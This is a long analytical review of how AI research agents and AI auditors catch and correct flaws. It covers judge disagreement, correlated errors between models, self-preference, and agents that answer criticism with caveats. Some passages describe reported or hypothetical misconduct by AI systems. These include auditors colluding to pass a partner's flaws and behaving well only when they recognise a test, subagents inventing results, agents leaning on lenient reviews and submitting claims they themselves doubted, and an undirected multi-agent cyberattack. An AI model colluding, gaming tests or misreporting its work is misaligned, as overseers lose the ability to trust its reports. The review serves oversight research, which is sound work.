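These misses had little to do with whether the numbers were right. Some sentences reported so many numbers that the words around each one matched its label poorly. Some files contained grids of similar results, so the decoys matched equally well, and others used labels too generic to identify anything.

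An unsupported number is not necessarily invented. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. One paper gave 1.57 as a measure of overhead in a quantum circuit, but in the files it was the time in seconds that one step took. The other six appeared in no available file, though an agent could have calculated them while writing without saving the result. All 53 should be corrected, but a project that recorded them all as fabrications would be wrong about the 47 and would have no proof for the six.

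Comparisons between agents need similar caution. The program certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers but only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute such gaps to how traceable the numbers are, because the program certified about half of the traceable numbers in their sample, whether they came from GPT-5.6 Sol or from other agents. But they aimed to draw about 40% of the sample from certified numbers, which pushes the agents' figures closer together. The program certified 63% of all Sol's numbers. If about 92% of those certifications were right, it must have certified at least 58% of Sol's traceable numbers, against about 35% for all agents together. So part of the gap between agents may exist because some keep records that a program can match more easily.

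The downgrade rate also depends on the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the submissions and passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The same papers would have a downgrade rate of 60% with Claude Opus 5.5 and 80% with GPT-6 Astra. Each judge was very consistent when it graded a paper repeatedly, so an overseer who repeated the audit with the same judge would see a stable rate. The disagreement does not show whether GPT-6 Astra was too strict or Claude Opus 5.5 too lenient.

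Human research gets similar treatment. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) describes an AI audit of the 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. Ninety-two of them made at least five claims that an agent could test. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34 of these papers, and the article's opening describes the other 58 as impossible to reproduce. Some papers had real faults. One advertised training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%. Other failures came from missing files or outdated software, and four papers depended on models that had since gone offline. The label "not reproducible" may be fair for papers that failed in these ways, but their findings could still be correct.

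### 872 "major errors" in astrophysics

In November 2026, a widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The post mentions an audit of 50,000 papers, but *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) explains that nearly all of them received only a shallow screening for signs such as plagiarism or leftover chatbot text, which found very little. The 872 errors come from a closer check of 659 papers, an average of 1.3 per paper.

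Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey about the findings, and Torrey examined "a few" that concerned papers he already knew. The first on the list was an objection to a 2015 paper on how the chemical makeup of galaxies changes over time. According to the AI, the paper's simulations matched observations only because the authors had mixed different calibration methods. Torrey thought calling the results a match was perhaps generous, but that the evidence supported it and there was no error. The AI's proposed correction relied too heavily on one calibration, which astronomers generally avoid because individual calibrations are uncertain. Torrey coauthored a paper that criticizes the 2015 claim, so he had no obvious reason to defend it.

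Durrett concludes that many of the 872 are the AI's errors and not the astrophysicists'. That may well be right, but Torrey's sample can't show how many. If "a few" means five, he checked 0.6% of the list, and he chose entries he was familiar with. Even if he had picked five at random and all were false alarms, the 95% confidence interval for the share of false alarms on the whole list would start at about 48%. Without expert rulings, the people who published the list can't say how many of the 872 are real errors either.

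By contrast, experts reviewed 316 of the mistakes flagged by the AI checker in *To Err Is Human* and confirmed 83% of them. The checker also proposed a correct fix for 76% of the mistakes it identified. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. It flagged a mistake in five, and he confirmed all five himself. One was in a paper he had coauthored, in a section whose calculation he had already doubted.

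Auditing may be easier in mathematics, because the validity of a step in a proof is less open to argument than whether a simulation "matches" observations. But even correct objections do not always justify a downgrade. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger graded counterexamples that AI had found to statements in 656 papers posted before August 2026. The AI found at least one in 64% of the papers. In 28% of the papers, the worst problem was a statement that was false as literally worded but clear in its intended meaning, and in another 30% it was an easily repaired error. Only 6% had a central claim that needed reworking. So even if every objection were correct, D could be anywhere from 6% to 64%, depending on how serious a problem must be to count as a downgrade.

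### What a stricter prompt does

Overseers who worry about missed flaws may tell the auditor to be harsher. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, tested the effect of this instruction on twelve models. They took 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, another machine learning conference, and removed the experimental results. The models had to decide whether each proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis. The correct answers came from the conference's reviewers, who had scored 458 of the papers low for soundness and 641 high.

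A standard prompt asked the models for a structured assessment. A stricter one told them to treat a proposal as unsound unless its idea and experimental design were clearly strong. About 42% of the proposals were unsound, so an auditor that approved everything would have a remaining error of about 42%. The rates below count a rejection as a downgrade.

| Model and prompt | Catch rate (S) | False-downgrade rate (F) | D | Remaining error |
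|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve models, standard | 26.0% | 8.2% | 16% | 37% |
| Twelve models, strict | 80.1% | 63.8% | 71% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 64.6% | 25.4% | 42% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 100% | 100% | 100% | None approved |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 28.2% | 2.8% | 13% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 72.2% | 33.6% | 50% | 23% |

On average, the stricter prompt more than quadrupled D with the same models and proposals. The gap between S and F fell slightly, from 18 points to 16, so the models became harsher without getting better at telling good proposals from bad. A somewhat larger share of the approved proposals was sound, but the models now rejected nearly two-thirds of all sound proposals.

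GPT-5.4 was the best of the twelve models under the standard prompt by the researchers' main measure, but it rejected every proposal under the strict prompt. A model's good results under one prompt are therefore little evidence of how it will perform under another. Claude Opus 4.6 became more discriminating under the strict prompt, and its gap widened from 25 points to 39. Harsher instructions can improve an auditor, but a project has to remeasure both S and F after changing the prompt.

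The error rates are only approximate because the conference's reviewers had read the full papers, including results hidden from the models. Some low-scoring proposals may have been reasonable plans carried out badly. To check this, twelve machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. Under the standard prompt, the models approved 65% of the proposals these researchers considered unsound, compared with 74% of those the reviewers considered unsound. So the models were too lenient by either measure, although perhaps less so than the main figures suggest. Newer models may do better, and judging a plan is a different task from auditing a finished result with code and logs.

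### What makes a downgrade believable

Downgrades are most convincing when someone else can repeat the step that exposed the fault, which readers can't do when a referee only gives an opinion that a method looks weak. The agent that withdrew its paper from the journal had rerun the work without the leaked answers, and the drop from 91.7% to 64.6% showed that the leak mattered. A mathematical counterexample is even easier to check, because a reader can substitute it into the theorem without knowing anything about the auditor.

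A check can mislead even when the auditor has actually run it. Maier describes how agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a service refuses further requests, as a "collapse" in a system's ability to improve itself. An auditor could similarly reject a sound result because its script ran out of memory or a file was missing. The auditor should rerun the check in a fresh environment, identify the cause of the failure, and confirm that the same script passes on a version known to be sound. If it can't do this, "not verified" is a more accurate label than "false".

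Some disputes have to go to an expert, especially those about interpretation. A script could not have determined whether the galaxy simulations matched the observations well enough to justify the wording. Projects can't get expert rulings on everything, but they can get them for a random sample of downgrades to estimate precision. To estimate F, experts would also have to review results that passed, since most sound results may never have drawn an objection.

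Expert rulings are not perfectly reliable either. In the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, two annotators labeled the same 48 numbers and agreed on 94% of them. But when the first annotator relabeled 20 numbers from the earlier sample without seeing the original labels, only 15 labels matched. In the other five cases, the annotator switched to finding that the number came from the wrong source. If an auditor and one expert disagree about a borderline claim, a second expert should rule on it before the project counts the objection as a false alarm.

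## When the producing and auditing agents make the same mistakes

An audit adds little if the auditing agents make the same mistakes as the producing agents. If a project's agents often misread a certain statistical test and its auditors are copies of the same model, the auditors will probably pass papers with that error. The project will then report fewer downgrades than it should.

### Four ways to pass a flawed result

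In this example, the auditor fails to recognize the flaw because it had the same training as the producer. Researchers have measured such shared errors many times, but mostly on exam questions or choices between two answers, not on research papers.

An auditor may also favor a paper because it reads like the auditor's own writing. Researchers have measured this self-preference too, and it is usually small.

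An auditor may accept a claim because the paper asserts it confidently, though the evidence for this is thinner. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning, and had twelve AI reviewers look for them. One group of errors included "phantom evidence", such as a remark added to one paper that shorter baselines had performed worse "in our preliminary checks", although the paper reports no such checks. Excluding two very weak systems, the reviewers caught 41% of the errors in this group in astrophysics and 45% in machine learning, compared with 54% and 71% of typos and other cosmetic slips. Deference could produce this pattern, but the group also included broken cross-references and methods that contradicted the results. A direct test would give auditors the same flaw in confident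 and in hesitant wording.

Finally, an auditor may recognize a flaw and pass it anyway because it and the producer are working toward a common aim. Only this case is collusion in the ordinary sense, and in research auditing it is mostly hypothetical. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) mentions scheming between similar agents only as a future possibility. Agents can act together in ways nobody intended. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a cyberattack in July 2026 that involved about 700 of OpenAI's agents and that no person had directed. But that attack is not evidence that auditors hide flaws in research.

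All four lower the catch rate and therefore the self-correction rate, so a low self-correction rate does not show which of them caused it.

### Measuring correlated errors

Two auditors have correlated errors if one is more likely than usual to miss a flaw when the other misses it. To measure this, a researcher can give both auditors the same flawed results, write 1 for each miss and 0 for each catch, and calculate the correlation between the two columns. A correlation of 0 means that one auditor's misses say nothing about the other's. If both have the same miss rate, a correlation of 1 means that they miss exactly the same flaws. For two auditors that each miss a share m of flaws, with correlation ρ, the share that both miss is:

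m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two auditors each miss 20% of flawed results and their errors are independent, both miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If their errors are fully correlated, both miss the same 20%, and the second auditor catches no additional flaws. The table applies these rates to a project in which 200 of 1,000 results are flawed, the auditors never object to a sound result, and one objection is enough to downgrade a result.

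| Correlation (ρ) | Flaws both miss | D | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 19.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 18.6% | 1.8% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 17.9% | 2.5% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 17.3% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 16.0% | 4.8% |

The remaining error nearly quintuples from top to bottom, but D falls by only about three percentage points. An overseer who saw a D of 17% could not tell whether the auditors were nearly independent or nearly identical. Auditors with correlated errors also agree more often about what they find, which can make an audit look more thorough than it was.

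Auditors trained differently can still make correlated errors if some flaws are hard for everyone. With a detailed prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 missed 39% of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in astrophysics papers, and Claude Opus 4.7 missed 47%. If their misses were independent, both models would miss 18% of the errors. But because each missed about 80% of the errors in how papers described their sources and far fewer of the others, both would miss about 23% of all the errors even if their misses were independent within each type. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. Missing a flaw because everyone finds it hard is as damaging for an overseer as missing one that only similar models overlook.

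### Similar models and more accurate models

Goel and colleagues studied how similarity affects one model's judgment of another. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time, for example, will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. The researchers therefore measured agreement beyond chance:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

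Their version uses the probability that each model gives to each possible answer, so two different wrong answers count as disagreement.

They then had nine models judge answers by 39 models to up to 8,707 exam questions. The judges had no answer key and relied on their own knowledge, much like an auditor with only the text of a paper. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because more accurate models deserve higher scores and may also resemble the judge more. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

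*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model as a judge, grading other models' answers against its own. If both models had chosen the same wrong answer, the judge marked it correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. A later test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

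Both groups also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. After accounting for chance, mistakes overlapped more among the more accurate models. They could not show what causes the trend, and the models they tested are now old. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. They asked models which of two responses was better and compared the choices with trusted labels. Five small open-weight models were right about 66% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.20. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

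The three strong models are still better judges, because they make far fewer errors. But using two of them together helps less than their accuracy suggests. If each is wrong on 8% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.6%. With a correlation of 0.56, both will be wrong on 4.8%, more than seven times as many. An overseer who assumed independence would underestimate the rate of shared errors by a larger factor with these models than with weaker ones.

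### Nine judges, two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli took their majority label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. For n judges with average correlation ρ, the effective number of independent judges is:

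n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the nine models, the effective number of independent votes is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, so the average of their votes is about as uncertain as the average of two independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation (ρ = 0.391) would never raise the effective number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators are equivalent to four to six independent votes on such tasks.

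All nine models were wrong about 51 of the 1,000 pairs, and the panel was right 91% of the time when it was unanimous. If the models' errors had been independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong about fewer than one pair, and unanimous verdicts to be right over 99.9% of the time. An auditing project that treats unanimous approval by nine models as near certainty could be overconfident for a similar reason.

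The nine models were worth only 2.7 votes even on the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Their shared errors therefore don't come only from ambiguous pairs, where a "wrong" model may simply have disagreed with a narrow human majority. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among pairs of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.06, so difficulty, at least as measured by human disagreement, explains little of the original correlation. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.391 to 0.456. The two-vote figure is specific to these models and to short classification tasks, and Kohli cautions that the correlation may differ for work such as code review.

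A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online products, 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 votes, but the panel was more accurate than any single judge. On Colombian law, by contrast, a vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%.

Auditors don't have to vote, though. At least one of the 15 models gave the right answer to 98% of the legal questions, but the majority often outvoted it. If an auditor objects with a counterexample or a script that others can run, a project can check that objection regardless of how many other auditors approved the result. This makes better use of whatever independence the auditors have, but someone also has to test the false alarms.

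### Preference for one's own work

Early studies found that language models prefer their own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews later work and describes the effect as real but small, varied and mostly a matter of style. In one study it cites, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. In another, when questions had checkable answers, strong judges mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were right. The paper's own analysis found that models share a strong preference for model-written text but detected no extra preference for their own. Replacing an auditor with another company's model would not remove a preference that both models have.

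Studies of actual reviews also show little sign of favoritism. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine learning conferences, using word frequencies to estimate which texts AI had helped to write. At one conference, AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. After controlling for paper quality, the difference no longer looked like favoritism, because AI-assisted reviews were lenient toward weak papers in general and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak. Reviews written entirely by AI were worse, with scores that barely distinguished good papers from bad ones.

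*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had three agents score 117 agent-written papers, including their own, and found that differences in leniency between reviewers mattered more than favoritism. Kimi Code was the most lenient overall, but it did not give its highest scores to its own papers. Zubeldia and colleagues used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to judge whether each review had found a planted error. The judges were no more likely to credit reviews by their own company's model. This test covered the grading of reviews, not papers, and it could not detect a preference that all three judges share.

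The evidence that models overlook their own mistakes is stronger. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, even after adjusting for each model's leniency and how convincing its errors were. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models also accepted wrong solutions from their own family too readily, and that the more similar two models were, the more often one accepted the other's errors. An auditor that shares the producer's misconceptions would behave this way even if it had no preference for its own style.

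An auditor may also miss errors in its own work simply because they are hard to spot. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own answers. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's answers, so Gemini's poor result was probably due partly to the difficulty of spotting those errors. To find out whether an auditor is too lenient with its own model's work, a project therefore needs a second auditor to check the same work.

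### An auditor from another developer

The usual remedy is to have another company's model do the audit, as Gusev and Bernal Neira sometimes did. Three studies compared the correlation between models from the same developer or family with that between models from different ones. The last column of the table uses the formula above to give the share of flaws that two auditors would both miss if each missed 20%.

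| Study | Task | Correlation, same developer | Correlation, different developers | Flaws both would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Comparing sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 | 11.0% → 10.2% |
| *SynthAVE* | Labeling products | 0.53 | 0.34 | 12.5% → 9.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Choosing the better response | 0.40 | 0.42 | 10.4% → 10.7% |

If errors were independent, the figure would be 4%. Changing the developer removes less than half of the excess over that in each case, and none of it in one. The last column is only a rough guide to auditing, because these correlations come from other tasks and count false alarms as well as misses.

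Changing developers may help more than these studies indicate if the alternative is an exact copy of the producing agent, since most of their same-developer pairs are not copies. *When Does a Second Model Help?* compared reviews of the same documents and measured overlap as the number of findings two reviews shared divided by the number that either made. The overlap was 52% for two reviews by one model and 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. The paper does not treat this as a test of correlated errors, because two reviews can also share correct findings.

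A different company name does not guarantee a different model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no public statement that the two were related. In Kohli's panel, the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

Hossain and colleagues got more independence by mixing strong and weak models, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. They also simulated a group of judges with the same bias failing together. The average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, as it would in a more independent panel, but the majority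 verdicts became less reliable. An overseer should therefore measure how many flaws the auditors miss together and not rely on the average correlation alone.

The new auditor also has to be good at finding flaws. When Zubeldia and colleagues requested referee reports with a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. If their errors were independent, the two together would catch 65%. Two runs of GPT-5.5 would catch 72% if the correlation between their errors were 0.5, and would beat the mixed pair at any correlation below about 0.8. A detailed prompt raised Gemini's catch rate to 37%. If Gemini's errors were still independent of GPT-5.5's, the mixed pair would then do slightly better than two runs of GPT-5.5 with a correlation of 0.5.

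Zubeldia and colleagues also built a reviewer, Skepthical, that combines models from three developers with tools for checking calculations and sources. It caught 71% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 alone, with a 471-word prompt, caught 69% and 76%. On clean papers, though, only 3% to 4% of Skepthical's objections were clearly false, compared with 17% to 21% for GPT-5.5 with that prompt. The test does not isolate the effect of mixing developers' models, because Skepthical also had tools and used older OpenAI models.

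An auditing agent that checks different evidence may catch more shared mistakes than one from a different developer. Skepthical, which must retrieve and read the papers that an author cites, caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 29%. One of the others, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, could have retrieved the same papers but never did. Claude Code did run calculations when given detailed instructions, and it caught 91% of the numerical errors, compared with 79% for the same model without tools. Retrieval gave no such advantage in machine learning, perhaps because the models already knew that literature well. But where a model's knowledge is incomplete, reading the source or running the calculation can expose an error that two models would otherwise share.

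### Telling shared errors from intent

If an auditor passes an obvious flaw, an overseer may wonder whether it did so on purpose. Repeating the audit while changing one thing at a time would help the overseer find out, because a deliberate pass and a mistake would lead to different results.

| Change | Shared errors | Preference for own style | Deference to confident wording | Deliberate agreement |
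|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the same flaw in an unrelated model's paper | No change | More catches | No change | More catches |
| Rewrite the paper in a plain, neutral style | No change | More catches | More catches | No change if the auditor still knows the author |
| Tell the auditor that an unrelated model wrote the paper | No change | Little change | No change | More catches, if the auditor believes it |

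An overseer would need to repeat each comparison across many flaws, because auditors often give different answers on different runs and a single missed flaw is compatible with every column.

An auditor that could have caught a flaw did not necessarily hide it. The auditor in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* usually missed a subtle leak of future data until the prompt listed that flaw, and nothing suggests that it was hiding anything.

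Stronger evidence of intent would be a log in which the auditor identifies the flaw, recognizes that it is serious, and leaves it out of the report to protect the producer. A log without such reasoning would not rule out intent, because a model's written reasoning may be incomplete. The pattern of misses could also help distinguish intent from shared error. Shared errors should depend on the kind of flaw, not on how much a downgrade would hurt the producer. If an auditor catches difficult flaws that matter little to the producer but passes easy ones that would discredit its paper, similar training is a poor explanation. The auditor might still be acting alone, perhaps because it expects a reward for approving papers. To show an agreement, an overseer would also need evidence linking the two agents, such as messages between them or leniency that disappears when a different agent is the producer.

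Whether the agents share errors or collude deliberately affects how far an overseer can trust later tests. If they share errors, the auditor should miss the same kinds of flaw in a test as in ordinary work, so a good test can reveal them. A colluding auditor could do well whenever it recognizes a test and still pass its partner's flaws in ordinary work. Its catch rate on the test would then be weak evidence about the results the project releases.

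## From objection to changed claim, and what rewards do to the rate

Even if an auditor finds a flaw and reports it honestly, the released paper may still mislead readers, because the producing agent decides how to respond. The agent can repair the work, weaken the claim, add a caveat that changes little, or ignore the objection. The formula for remaining error omits these choices because it counts only flaws in results that passed the audit.

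Suppose a project has 1,000 results, 200 of them flawed, and the auditor objects to 160 of the flawed ones and to no sound ones. The producer revises all 160, so D is 16%. By the formula, the remaining error is 4.8%, which is the 40 missed flaws divided by the 840 results that passed. But suppose 40 of the revisions only add a caveat below a headline that is still misleading. If the project releases the revised results along with the rest, 80 of the 1,000 results (8%) are flawed, though D is still 16%.

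### Caveats in place of corrections

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, observed how agents handle criticism over several days. They took the central question from each of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 in model credits. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, and rejected both with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

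A subagent that saw only the finished PDF reviewed each draft and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The researchers had also told the agents to use three outside AI reviewing tools. One of these, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, while the other outside reviews were much harsher. Both agents gave the lenient verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. When reviewers objected to the basic soundness of the work, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats but did not rethink the data or methods.

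One question was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have shifted away from what the model was built for. The agent ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The human expert called this inference "a huge leap". In its own final review, the agent had made the same objection, that the failure of six hand-designed statistics does not establish a general conclusion. It submitted the paper anyway, with more than half of its model credits unspent.

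The other paper was about the personas that language models adopt. The human expert found it "dense and heavily hedged", and the agent's reviewer complained of a 40-line block of hedging. Narrowing a claim counts as a downgrade, so a project that recorded these revisions faithfully could report a self-correction rate of 100% for the two papers, even though the experts rejected both.

Kirgis and colleagues think the agents had trouble setting priorities. The AI reviews contained many of the criticisms the experts considered most damaging, but listed them among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about equal weight. The task may have contributed too, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had failed to answer the question.

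Agents handled simple factual errors better. The researchers found five cases in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented results, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check its subagents, had caught all five. An agent can correct a wrong number by replacing it, but has to run new experiments to correct a poor choice of data.

The harsh reviews are weak evidence that the AI reviewers could tell good papers from bad. The experts rejected both papers, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. But the reviews overlapped with the experts' specific criticisms, which suggests that they had some substance.

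### Forty findings and no refusals

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), the research agents accepted every criticism in their reviews. In each of five runs, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose a research question, carried out the study and wrote a paper. Claude Opus 5.5 then reran the study from its records and wrote a review. The five reviews contained 40 findings, and the research agents adopted 29 fully and 11 partly.

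A conscientious producer with an excellent reviewer would accept every objection, but so would a producer that agrees with whatever a reviewer writes. The agreeable producer would also weaken sound claims whenever the reviewer was wrong, so its project's high self-correction rate would include both valid and mistaken changes.

Some of the corrections were clearly justified. One study tested whether satellite data improved the matching of similar wetlands. The agent had planned a control in which it shuffled the satellite data, and the shuffled data changed the results about as much as the real data did. The draft's abstract still presented the improvement without the qualification required by a rule the agent had written in advance. After the review, the agent wrote that it had not established an improvement due to the satellite data. In another run, the abstract led with the largest of four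 estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. The agent added those conditions in its revision.

The research agents rejected some advice. Before each study, GPT-6 Astra had criticized the agent's five best candidate questions, making 119 points over the five runs. The agents adopted 89 of these at least partly and rejected 30. If they had rejected review findings at the same rate, independently, the chance of adopting all 40 would have been about one in 100,000, so they treated the two kinds of criticism differently. The review findings may have been better founded, since Claude had rerun the code, or the agents may have treated a review as something to satisfy. Many of the earlier points were also easy to reject, because they concerned candidates the agent had already dropped or papers it had not read in full.

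Adopting a finding did not always remove the weakness. In one study, the adjustment under test had little to correct, so its lack of effect was largely predictable. Rewriting the paper to say so doesn't make the result more informative. Two other models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, later reviewed each final paper twice, and in 19 of their 20 reviews they judged the main answer partly predictable from the design.

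Claude did not review the final versions. Gemini and Muse did, but they saw only the papers, not the code, data or records, so they could not properly check whether the agents had resolved the 40 findings. Nobody scored the papers both before and after revision, so Fujimura could not estimate how much the reviews had helped.

A project could learn more by giving the producer a few deliberately wrong objections. A producer that corrects in good faith should use its records to refute most of them, while one that merely complies would accept them. The original reviewer should also see the revised paper, because the producer's note that it has adopted a finding is only its own opinion of the revision.

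### Rejecting one false claim and defending another

An agent may correct one claim and, in the same project, defend another that its own data contradict. Steven Eulig describes such cases in *Position*, a June 2026 paper based on 28 attempts by coding agents at a physics problem. The agents had a simulation of a light detector buried in ice and had to find a feature in the timing of the light that distinguishes muons from electrons. In seven attempts, the agent reached a result that held up under the conditions it cited, but defended it with physics that its own data contradicted or with a general rule that failed elsewhere.

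Seven of the 28 agents had received background notes containing the false statement that electrons produce a larger share of their light at the very beginning. All seven rejected it because their data showed the opposite. Two of them then chose another feature, the spread of the arrival times, and defended it with claims that their own tables refuted. One claimed that light from muons naturally spreads over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although it had measured 6.7 at the shortest distance. A log of corrections would include both agents' rejections of the false statement but not their new errors.

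Caveats did not prevent this kind of mistake. An agent could acknowledge where its feature stopped working and still give a false explanation of why it worked elsewhere. Instructing agents to challenge their own conclusions did not reliably prevent it either. Three of five Claude Opus 4.6 agents made the mistake under an open-ended prompt, and none of five did under a five-step procedure that included such a challenge. But both Gemini 2.5 agents that followed the procedure made it. The procedure also specified the distances the agents had to test, which could explain the improvement with Claude.

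Eulig proposes using the agent's explanation to make a prediction for conditions the agent did not use to justify it, then checking that prediction in the simulation. This test flagged four of the seven cases, and recalculating a measure already known to work flagged the other three. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the cases, so flagging all seven does not show how well the checks would do on new ones. The study is also small, uses older models and relies on one person's classifications. It shows that such mistakes happen, but the 25% is not an estimate of how common they are.

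### Checks written in code

A project can leave its agents less choice about how to respond to an objection. *OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which ordinary code checks each stage. If the work fails a check, the agent is told why and has to keep working until it passes or runs out of steps. In 36 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, each on a different dataset, the checks rejected the agents' work 115 times. Only four runs had no rejections.

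The most common problem, which caused 51 rejections in 26 of the 36 runs, was that the agent had left an analysis without a statistically significant result among its findings. Another 49 rejections occurred because the agent had left a required field blank. Only one was for a number that appeared in no program output, so these agents seldom invented numbers, though they often tried to present weak results as findings.

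This system's self-correction rate depends on whether it is counted by run or by analysis. The checks rejected something in 32 of 36 runs (89%), but many of those rejections were for paperwork. The agents removed 67 of 332 analyses (20%) from their papers. An outsider who had only the finished papers would see neither the rejections nor the removals, and might estimate the rate at zero.

The 67 removals may not all have been corrections. The rules require an agent to remove every nonsignificant analysis except the main one from the manuscript, but not from the log. The agent must still count the removed tests when it adjusts for having run many tests, which prevents one common abuse. But a nonsignificant result is not an error if the paper describes it accurately. If a robustness check fails and is removed under the rule, the headline claim will look better supported than it is. Li and colleagues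 present the rule as a safeguard against promoting weak results, but readers would learn more from a paper that kept those results and labeled them clearly.

Code can confirm that an agent has filled in the blank field about what its data cannot establish, but not that the answer is right. An agent can therefore pass by writing a plausible sentence.

### Why scientists rarely withdraw their own claims

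Human researchers also notice flaws they never correct in public. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) reports on the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which collected statements from psychologists who no longer trusted one of their own published findings. The project received only 13, so the team ran an anonymous survey across disciplines. Almost half of respondents had lost confidence in a finding they published, according to *Research Ethics*, a Social Science Space post by the project's lead author. The sample was not representative, so the share among all researchers could be quite different. Rohrer and colleagues conclude that such doubts are surprisingly common but rarely enter the public record.

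Fear for one's reputation is one likely reason. Rohrer (2021), in *A self-correcting fallacy*, writes that researchers see self-correction as infrequent, difficult and damaging to reputation. Some evidence suggests that they overestimate the damage. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, compared earlier papers by authors who had a retraction with closely matched papers by others. After a retraction, citations to each earlier paper fell by an average of 6.9% a year, but there was no such loss when the authors had reported the error themselves.

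This does not prove that reporting an error protects an author. The errors people report themselves may be more innocent than other errors, and colleagues may be responding to that. Citations to earlier work also don't measure other harms, such as losing the paper or embarrassing a coauthor.

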